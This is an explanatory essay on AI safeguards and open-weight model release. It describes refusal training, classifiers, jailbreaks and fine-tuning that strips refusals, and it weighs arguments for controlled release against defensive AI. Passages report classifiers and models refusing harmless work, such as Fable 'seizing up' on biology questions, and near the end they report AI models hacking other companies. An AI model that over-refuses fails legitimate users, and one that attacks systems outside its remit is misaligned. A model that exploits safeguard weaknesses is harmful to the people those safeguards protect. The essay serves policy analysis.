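# Can built-in safeguards stop AI misuse after release, and can defensive AI make up for their failure?

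## Safeguards and what release does to them

Companies that build general-purpose AI models try to keep people from using them for fraud, hacking and more serious harms. A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are behaviors the model learns in training, and others are programs and staff that monitor the model while it runs. This distinction becomes important once a model leaves its developer's servers.

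A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn a request into an answer, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. With a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or another provider, and users send their requests there. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, anyone can download them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can touch to models published with their weights, data and code and no limits on use. For safeguards the big step comes between the fourth level and the fifth, where the weights become public. (Most of these models are not "open source" in the programmer's sense,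 because their developers keep back the training code and data.)

### One request, two routes

If a user asks a hosted model for a program that will break into a hospital's patient records, several things can stop the request.

One safeguard is built into the model itself. After a model has learned language and facts from a huge body of text, developers train it to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers usually shape a model's behavior. People provide sample answers and rate the model's own, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. The resulting tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the model's weights.

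If the model starts to comply anyway, the exchange may still be caught by a classifier, a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage version for hacking requests. A detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model. That model, trained on examples of forbidden exchanges, combines the detector's result with its own to decide whether to block the exchange. If it does, the user on most interfaces gets an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, which holds as long as the classifiers catch the hacking requests.

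Providers also monitor accounts, because a month of messages can reveal misuse that a single message would not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" after trained refusals and classifiers. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests. A provider can close an account if the evidence is serious enough. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement can penalize researchers who are studying safety. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic added a bounty program for flaws in its defenses and a rapid-response process for newly found ones.

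All of these layers have drawbacks. Anthropic says its classifiers will continue to block some harmless work, and OpenAI warns users that safety checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks. But a provider can adjust them from month to month. Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms at launch than its predecessor, Fable 5, and it allows searches for flaws in source code, which Anthropic regards as mostly defenders' work.

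Now suppose the same user downloads gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model takes up about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes refusal training for this model too, so the unmodified model may well refuse to attack the hospital. If it doesn't, no other safeguard blocks the request. The request never reaches OpenAI, so the company can't screen it or close the user's account. OpenAI tells businesses building on the model that they may need to add their own protections to match those around its hosted products. A company making a hospital chatbot has good reason to add them, but an intruder doesn't. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off even the filters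 a developer ships with the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (leaving dangerous material out of the training data) | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Developer can revise it in the next model | Goes with the copy; the holder can try to teach what is missing |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Developer can retrain and replace the model | Goes with the copy; the holder can train it away |
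| Classifiers | Around the model | Provider runs them on every request | Absent, or the holder can disable them |
| Account monitoring | Provider's records | Provider can connect requests over time | No central record of use |
| Bans and identity checks | Provider's accounts | Provider can cut a user off | No account to close |
| Withdrawal | Provider's servers | Provider can pull the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |

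A download includes only the safeguards in the first two rows. Some newer safeguards depend on both the model's weights and the developer's own systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to become more cautious with users flagged as high risk. The weights contain this behavior, but the flag comes from OpenAI's account systems, so a copy of Astra on someone's own machine would not receive it.

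Anthropic's current line-up gives a good idea of how much can depend on safeguards outside a model's weights. It sells the same weights as two products, so both have the same refusal training. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public behind the classifiers described above, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those protections for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. In one test with the safeguards off and some of the Firefox browser's usual defenses missing, the model turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. A member of the public who asks Fable 5.1 for the same thing should get a response from Opus 4.8 instead. Anyone who obtained the weights would have the model without the classifiers.

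Attackers could also steal the weights of a model that its developer never published. Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief could strip a hosted model's safeguards just as the holder of an open-weight model can, and would have a more capable model to start from. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

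### What a developer can take back

The last row of the table deserves a closer look, because it concerns mistakes that nobody foresaw at release.

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The problem was the model's behavior rather than misuse, but the same measures would work against misuse.

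Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. (One user or automated system can account for many downloads.) OpenAI had no such control over that model, and said on release day that determined attackers could retrain it and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. The comparison concerns what OpenAI could do in each case and does not depend on gpt-oss-120b having turned out to be dangerous.

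Government action can also take a hosted model offline. Anthropic released Fable 5, the forerunner of Fable 5.1, on June 9, 2026. The Trump administration then imposed export controls on it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. Anthropic could cut off and restore access because it hosted the model.

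For open weights, the closest thing to withdrawing a model is asking Hugging Face or GitHub to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users. It does little to stop motivated users, who can use copies that other people saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. Developers can partly address this by releasing in stages, giving access to successively larger groups and looking for problems before the weights go out. This lets them find some problems while they can still change course, but it doesn't help with problems that turn up a year after release.

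### Getting past a safeguard and getting rid of it

People defeat safeguards in two quite different ways, and news reports often use one word for both.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models, but attempts on a hosted model pass through the provider's systems, where classifiers may stop them or staff may notice them afterwards. Once the provider knows of a jailbreak, it can train the model or the classifiers against it. Bengio and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game, in which developers keep patching and attackers keep finding new ways in. Developers can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on that copy will keep working as long as the file is unchanged.

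Tampering means changing a model's weights so that its safeguards no longer work. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Most fine-tuning is for legitimate purposes, such as adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and it is one of the main attractions of open weights. But fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues add that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior, so a developer who only wants a better legal assistant may unintentionally weaken its refusals.

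A jailbreaker has to get past the safeguards with each new request, whereas someone who tampers with the model only has to disable them once. The altered model then complies by default, and others can download it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to know how to fine-tune one.

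Hosted models can be tampered with as well as jailbroken. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a paid service, and researchers have used such services to undo safeguards. The provider still holds the altered copy, though, and can shut it down. Open weights can also endanger hosted models, because an attacker can study a downloadable model at leisure and look for weaknesses that a similar hosted model shares.

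Training a model not to refuse does not by itself give it any knowledge it lacked. The table therefore lists data filtering separately, because a model that never learned a dangerous technique cannot explain it even after its refusals are removed. A determined person with a copy of the model can still try to train it on the missing material. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make this laborious enough. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort that tampering takes before a harmful ability or behavior returns.

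### Three questions

Arguments about AI misuse often treat three questions as one: whether someone can defeat a safeguard, whether defeating it enables real harm, and whether anyone else can prevent that harm. The answers can differ, as they may for the hospital intruder. He may get his downloaded model to write the program, but the program may not work, or may do only what free hacking tools already did. Even if it works, the hospital may have already repaired the flaw.

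OpenAI's own testing of gpt-oss-120b separates the question of whether a model's refusals can be removed from the question of how much an attacker gains by removing them. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and chemistry and in hacking. The company's internal safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High", the company's threshold for serious risk, in either area. They also found that at least one existing open model came close to matching it on most of the biological tests without such fine-tuning. So someone with the model could certainly remove the refusals, but in OpenAI's judgment would not have gained much by it. OpenAI was grading its own product against its own threshold, and the test covered only the training methods of August 2025, while the weights will remain available to anyone with better methods. Still,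 this kind of test is the right evidence for how much an attacker gains, unlike a count of defeated refusals.

Jailbreaks differ in the same way. Anthropic observes that some unlock only minor misbehavior, while others unlock a wide range of harmful help. After the Fable 5 dispute, it began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. Quartz (2026) reported that the scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily an attacker could put it to use, and how easily others could discover it. Readers usually can't learn any of this from a headline saying that researchers "broke" a model's safeguards.

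It is harder to be confident that defensive AI can make up for failed safeguards in the most capable models. OpenAI rates Astra at "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A capable attacker would gain a great deal if Astra's safeguards failed, so they matter far more than those of a less capable model.

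The third question concerns people who never use the model, such as hospital security teams, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and teachers of media literacy. Bengio and colleagues classify the work of these defenders as societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. AI can help both the defenders and their opponents. Some defensive measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work where AI is involved. They consider the balance between offensive and defensive AI uncertain.

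## Two cases: control the release, or defend outside the model

A developer that can't protect a model after release can withhold it or delay its release. Another option is to accept that people will misuse AI models and focus on spam filters, software repairs and other defenses that work whichever model an attacker has. Advocates made both cases most fully in 2023 and 2024, when open-weight models were much weaker than they are now. People still use these arguments, though some of the evidence is outdated.

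### Keeping the weights back

The first argument for controlling release is that publishing a capable model gives it to groups that could not build one themselves. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) estimated that hundreds or even thousands of military, criminal and terrorist organizations might want such a model. Only a few of them, mostly the armed forces and intelligence agencies of rich countries, could train one, because training could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and was much easier with chips that governments had begun to restrict.

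They can also afford to use it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents.

Harris, a former Meta employee, pointed to some less obvious problems besides the loss of the developer's safeguards. A provider can cap how much each user generates, while people with a downloaded copy are limited only by their own hardware. They could write a different piece of propaganda for every voter, or search stolen databases for people who are likely to fall for a scam. Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable of harm, not just less likely to refuse. One developer trained an open-weight model to write in the style of a web forum notorious for hate speech. Hugging Face eventually took the model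 down, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Since nobody can recall those copies, Harris wanted dangerous models in as few hands as possible. He compared this to nuclear nonproliferation, where some countries having the bomb is no reason to let others get it. He proposed that governments pause all new open-weight releases until removing a model's safeguards would take about as much effort as training a similar model from scratch. By the estimate above, removing Llama 2's safeguards would have had to cost more than a million dollars. Harris did not think every open-weight model was a threat, and he would accept the release of models that developers could show to be safe from harmful repurposing.

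Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done much more good than harm for most software and AI up to then. But they expected some much more capable models soon, and thought developers should not release those openly, "at least not initially".

They had to explain why AI might differ from open-source software, which is often safer for being public because more people find and repair its flaws. They used a test from two other researchers, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Under this test, whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders depends on how likely each was to get it anyway, how many people will work on fixes, whether good fixes exist and how easily they spread. Publication tends to help defenders in software, because attackers tend to find flaws anyway, and a patch usually fixes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

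Flaws in AI models take longer to fix than flaws in ordinary software, and the fixes seldom work completely, because developers often can't tell what inside the model causes the problem. Users also have less reason to install the fixes. A software patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing the weights of highly capable models would probably favor attackers, though they expected this to vary by model.

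### Releasing in stages

OpenAI tried a form of staged release in 2019 because it was worried about mass-produced disinformation. Between February and November, it published its GPT-2 model in four sizes, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that period, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

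Each of those stages permanently released weights to the public. Seger and colleagues proposed instead that the developer keep the model on its own servers during the trial and offer successively larger versions there. At each stage, the developer watches how people use the model and adds protections as needed. If it has to add many, that is a strong sign that it shouldn't publish the weights, because people with a downloaded copy could get around those protections.

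Staged release makes people who would benefit from the model wait, and competitors that don't wait can take the market, so Seger and colleagues thought it might need industry-wide regulation. They also suggested letting approved researchers download the weights early, but the weights can then leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had made them public.

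Some open-weight developers now favor staged releases too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend them for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened hosted access more widely, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a developer can stage a release and remain committed to open weights.

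### Concentrated power and uncooperative rivals

Withholding a model's weights leaves a few companies in charge of a technology that many people depend on. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a hosted model decides alone, for every user, what the model may do. Harris agreed that no single entity should be the gatekeeper.

Seger and colleagues replied that talk of "democratizing" AI mixes up who develops AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who makes the rules. Open weights help most with development, though few outsiders can afford the computing power to work on the largest models, and the original company can take outsiders' improvements back into its own products. Open weights help least with making the rules, because a company that publishes its weights makes that decision for everybody else without asking them. Seger and colleagues would rather see government regulation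 and public deliberation over the major decisions, with an independent body to choose which researchers get access.

This is a good argument that open weights are no substitute for democratic control. It is less reassuring to someone who depends on a hosted model now, since most of those institutions are still proposals. When the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration took Fable 5 offline for about two weeks in 2026, its users had no say. A hospital running a downloaded model would not have lost access to it.

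Controlling a model's release also achieves little if somebody else releases a similar one. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of OpenAI releasing its gpt-oss models, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

Harris anticipated this problem and wanted binding rules, because one reckless company could undo everyone else's restraint. But he was lobbying lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are all Chinese. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because building a bomb takes rare materials as well as knowledge, while anyone in the world can copy a model once it is public. Unless all the leading countries agree, holding back a model mainly gains time until someone publishes one as good, though that time may still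 be valuable if defenders use it.

### Why a model can't tell

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the opposing case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their argument would hold even if nobody ever defeated a safeguard.

In phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email might mention a deadline at work and ask the reader to look at a document, as many legitimate emails do. The harmful part is the document, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

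Narayanan and Kapoor think most misuse is like this. Whether help does harm depends on who asked for it and what they do with it, information the model usually doesn't have. Someone with bad intentions can leave out the incriminating details. So any rule built into the model will turn away some honest users and let some criminals get help. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, for example, describes a ransomware hacker who said he had used Llama to sort through the data he had stolen, but not for the break-in itself. Sorting documents is an ordinary office task, and no sensible developer would train a model to refuse it.

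They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user's purpose, so a model should refuse to make them. They first put nonconsensual sexual images of adults in the same group, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think many developers are right to block all nude images, because this burdens honest users far less than a ban on emails would.

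If a model can't make these judgments, defenses have to go where criminals use its output. For phishing, that means programs that scan incoming mail and lists that block known malicious web addresses. Both have existed for decades and work no matter who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted pre-release testers, who already know that any model can be misused, to find out what attackers would soon be able to do and warn defenders. They doubted that developers would do this well, since a company that found a serious danger would have to admit it or cancel the product. In a later test before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. This was closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, though OpenAI also judged the result.

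They agree with the advocates of control on one point, that account monitoring may give hosted models a safety advantage, especially when investigators can compare a user's requests with a later attack. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. But in 2024 they saw no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because providers published so little about it.

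Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. That seems right, because the argument from missing context is very strong for ordinary emails but much weaker when the request reveals its purpose. A user who asks for a program to break into a hospital's patient records has supplied plenty of context, and refusing does very little harm to honest users. Providers can also add context that a model lacks, as OpenAI does when it flags high-risk accounts to Astra. And a model that carries out a whole attack by itself, from choosing the victim to building the fake web page, has most of the facts that were missing in the phishing example. None of this helps much when someone is running a downloaded copy of the model.

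Defending outside the model also shifts the cost to others. Developers earn money from AI, while mail providers, schools and hospitals pay to protect themselves from its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this and think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost, but they saw no legal way to make developers pay.

Both sides want stronger defenses outside the model. Harris noted that most of the harms he feared need either a channel, such as a social network, or a vulnerable target, and he wanted binding deadlines for securing both. He differed from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in wanting new releases to stop until that work was done.

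### Counting only the added harm

To settle such disputes case by case, Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If an open-weight model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, publishing it adds little danger, even when the information is alarming.

They adapted their six-step framework from computer security. They tried it on seven published studies of misuse, including one by Julian Hazell on spear phishing (phishing emails tailored to a particular person).

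| Step | What it means for phishing | What Hazell's 2023 study provided |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who sends the emails, and what does the model do for them? | A clear answer: low-skilled criminals plan the scam and leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm does phishing do without open-weight models? | Some examples of successful scams, but no wider estimate |
| Existing defenses | How many of these emails do mail services and operating systems already stop? | Little on how well such defenses work |
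| Evidence of marginal risk | Do open-weight models help criminals get past those defenses? | None |
| Ease of new defenses | Can defenders adapt, perhaps with AI of their own? | Some discussion of AI-based defenses, but not of whether anyone needs them |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to be true for the conclusion to hold? | No explicit discussion |

The fourth step matters most, and its answer depends on what the model is compared with. Compared with a world without AI, a model that writes convincing personal emails at almost no cost could help criminals a good deal. Compared with hosted models, an open-weight model adds much less, because a hosted model will write the same innocent-looking email. Downloading the model mainly gives the criminal privacy, because no provider can notice one account requesting thousands of such emails. Compared with the open-weight models already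 in circulation, a new one may add almost nothing. All three comparisons are legitimate, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much a model helps criminals if they use different comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies. They faulted one of the six, by Seger and colleagues, for giving no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any cyberattack. That is a fair comment on the evidence of the time, but Seger and colleagues were mostly worried about models that did not exist yet, so there could be no incident reports for them. Kapoor and colleagues also said that a gap in a study doesn't mean the risk is absent.

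They also assessed two cases of their own, and judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for sexual images made without consent. For the low rating, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. Models can now turn known crashes in a web browser into working attacks, so those assumptions need to be checked again before anyone relies on the 2024 rating.

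The paper acknowledges that its framework can't determine whether a model should be released. The framework does not weigh the harm against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Untraced harms and small steps

The framework requires evidence that is often hard to get. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead authors, explained why in an interview for Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*. Investigators may know that someone is interfering in an election but not who is responsible, let alone whether they used a language model. Researchers also have little experience modeling how malicious people use AI. Results for an amateur hacker may not apply to a state, which might gain very little from an open-weight model because it could build its own.

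Bommasani saw very strong evidence that open-weight models add to the harm from sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. For other harms, the link to a particular model may be only a suspicion. Transformer reports that the security firm CrowdStrike suspects someone used Llama 2 to hack a North American financial company. If the model had been hosted, its provider would at least have had records. Misuse is therefore hardest to trace on open-weight models, whose marginal risk the framework was designed to measure, so a lack of traced cases is only weak reassurance.

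The disagreement is then largely about what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted more research first. If it showed significant marginal risk, governments could consider further measures, such as strengthening the systems that attackers target. They thought rules that weigh heavily on open developers needed a strong justification. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous, because AI was advancing quickly, nobody could easily verify that a model was safe, and society was already struggling to prevent harm from existing systems. Better data on phishing would not resolve this, because the two groups are worried about different mistakes. One is a needless restriction, which can be lifted later, though the benefits lost in the meantime can't be recovered. The other is a harmful release, which can't be reversed.

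Comparing a new model with existing ones has another weakness, which Petropoulos and colleagues call "a moving target". OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models already available, and the next developer could then compare its own model with gpt-oss.

Suppose ten model releases each raise phishing losses by 5 percent over the previous level. Every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference, yet losses would end up about 63 percent higher. Any one developer would also find it hard to justify holding back, because doing so would prevent only its own small share of the harm. This favors rules that apply to everyone, as Harris wanted, or at least a comparison with a fixed past date. The example assumes that defenses don't improve. If mail filters improve faster than phishing emails do, total losses could fall.

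Tse and colleagues share the concern about small increases adding up, and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also try to combine the two cases. They consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it and how capable a well-resourced attacker could make it by fine-tuning the weights, then compare that risk with society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once DNA suppliers screen their orders or hospitals have repaired their software. Open weights can also strengthen those defenses, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines.

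Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted models, so that a release well below that level needs only light checks. This standard loosens as hosted models improve, and a model that would have needed the most intensive testing two years earlier could qualify for the lightest. To limit this, the framework also sets "red lines", dangerous outcomes that call for suspending a release however the model compares with others. How much protection they give will depend on where developers draw them and whether developers test what a model can do with its safeguards removed.

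## The "good guy with an AI" argument

People who favor open-weight models often accept that criminals will get capable AI. They think this is tolerable because everyone else will have it too, and defenders will have more of it. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls people with this view the "good guy with an AI" people, after the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Alexander sums up their position with another adapted gun slogan, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". In 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models.

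Critics use the gun comparison to attack the argument. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, the security analyst David Wroe imagines giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" and hoping that the good guys outshoot the bad ones. He regards the "good guy with a gun" slogan as an ideological principle that gun deaths have discredited, though he grants that AI, unlike a gun, might solve many of humanity's problems.

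Evidence about guns can't settle the question, because AI differs from guns in ways that help both defenders and attackers. AI can help a defender find and repair a weakness before anyone attacks, whereas a gun protects its owner only by threatening or hurting the attacker. But a hacker can attack thousands of organizations from another country, while a gunman has to turn up in person and may meet an armed bystander.

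### LeCun and the police

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument in a January 2024 interview with TIME. The interviewer asked what would happen if powerful open models helped attackers more than defenders. LeCun first said that the models of the time were too limited for this to matter. He cited a RAND Corporation study that, in his account, found these models didn't make it easier to plan a biological attack.

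LeCun accepted that future systems would be "a different story". He saw two strategies for them. Developers could keep the technology secret and hope that the bad guys never got it, or they could open it up as widely as possible, so that progress was fast and the bad guys always trailed. He preferred openness, under which, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI".

Later the interviewer asked about a person who deliberately built an AI to dominate others. LeCun replied that smarter, good AIs would take it down, "the same way we have police or armies". The interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that people can buy guns anywhere in the United States, and many people there have very powerful weapons even though the police hold the legal monopoly.

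The interviewer asked, "And that's going well?" LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger than AI to people in North America. He then said the important question was whether there was a way for AI to go right, since anyone could imagine ways for it to go wrong.

LeCun was right about the state's monopoly on policing by force. The state can keep that exclusive right even when many other people own weapons. Police officers usually outnumber an armed criminal, and they can investigate, arrest and imprison him. But they have to identify him before they can arrest him, and someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with a provider.

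His other answers were weaker. How dangerous guns are compared with the AI of 2024 has little to do with whether armed defenders keep people safe. If anything, the fact that guns are still so dangerous in a country with so many armed police counts against him. And even if there is a way for AI to go right, it may not be likely.

LeCun's argument also doesn't explain why the bad guys would stay behind. If a developer publishes its best model, the bad guys get it on the same day as the good guys, so any lead the good guys have must come from something other than the model.

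### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto alongside a new generation of Llama models. It distinguished accidental harm from deliberate misuse, TIME reported. Zuckerberg expected openness to reduce accidents because more people could inspect and improve the models. Against deliberate misuse, he expected governments and large companies to use their own AI to police "less sophisticated actors". As long as everyone had similar generations of models, he argued, institutions with more computing power, or compute, could "check bad actors with less compute".

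The same model can run as a single copy on a desktop computer or as thousands of copies in a data center. A criminal with one copy might take several weeks to search a bank's website for flaws. The bank could run a thousand copies on the same day to search its own systems.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg extended the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, which he expects within a few years. He thinks safety will come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other. He argues that police and armies already have more weapons than criminals do, and that they will also have more compute to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" and, in some cases, more advanced models.

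Zuckerberg illustrates the balance with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but trials would be fairer than now if everybody had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, they would use it to strengthen every system.

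The courtroom is a very favorable example because two lawyers argue the same case, at an agreed time, before a judge who enforces the rules. A hacker chooses the victim and the moment, and the victim may not know an attack is under way. Giving both of them equally good AI doesn't change this. Wroe notes that Cold War strategists spent whole careers looking for a stable nuclear balance between two main players, while Zuckerberg is counting on a stable balance among billions.

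Besides wide distribution, Zuckerberg wants developers to give the government early versions of new models during training, so that officials can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished models. He also wants the developers to commit engineers to that work.

Critics disagree about how far Zuckerberg applies the argument to biology. Wroe claims that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his balance of power, and infers that the strategy can't be very reliable for hacking either. But Wroe (2026) published his article on August 5, before Zuckerberg's essay came out, in response to a media campaign that included a shorter op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), the op-ed recommended broad access as the answer to cyberattacks, but for biological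 risks it called on governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment. "Exempted" is a strong word for that difference.

Wroe's inference doesn't hold for the August essay, which contains no exemption. Zuckerberg names bioterrorism alongside hacking when he argues that society must generally give defenders more power and resources than bad actors have. He then says that biological and chemical risks call for "additional humility" because history offers few precedents. He would limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. So where the stakes are highest, he relies partly on controlling physical materials, which would work whatever AI either side had.

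In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. A promise to change strategy after the first harmful cases assumes that those cases are small. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also observes that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay closely match Meta's commercial interests. Zuckerberg made a similar accusation in 2024 against companies that sell access to hosted models. Both accusations are fair, but neither is evidence of whether the defenders would win.

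### What has to be true

LeCun and Zuckerberg never set out their argument as a list of premises, but it depends on at least these five:

1. Defenders have models at least as good as the attackers' models.
2. More compute gives defenders an advantage.
3. The advantage works against the kind of attack in question.
4. It reaches the people under attack.
5. It arrives in time.

The best support for the claim about models is that the best hosted models are ahead of the best open-weight models, by about six months in Alexander's estimate. A bank can therefore use a newer model than a criminal who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring.

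This support comes from companies that do not release their weights. If every developer published its best model at once, as LeCun's strategy suggests, the lead would disappear and defenders would have to rely on compute. The argument therefore supports tolerating open-weight models that are somewhat behind better than it supports publishing everything.

A better model may also be less helpful. Alexander complains that Anthropic's Fable "seizes up" when he asks it about biology, and a hospital's security team could run into the same problem when it asks about hacking. An attacker who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model doesn't have this problem. Companies can reduce the disadvantage by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a small hospital may not know that such a program exists or have anyone to apply.

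Storing the weights on a company's servers also may not keep them from a foreign government. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that most technology companies couldn't stop China from stealing their models. If so, keeping all models closed would leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg's point is a good one about major spy agencies. It doesn't cover an ordinary extortion gang, which can download a published model but probably couldn't steal a guarded one.

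LeCun and Zuckerberg also assume that the good guys can control their own AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, disputed this after AI models had hacked other companies at least three times. One of those models was Meta's. A bank that uses a thousand copies of a model for defense needs all of them to stay within the bank's systems.

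### Compute on the wrong side

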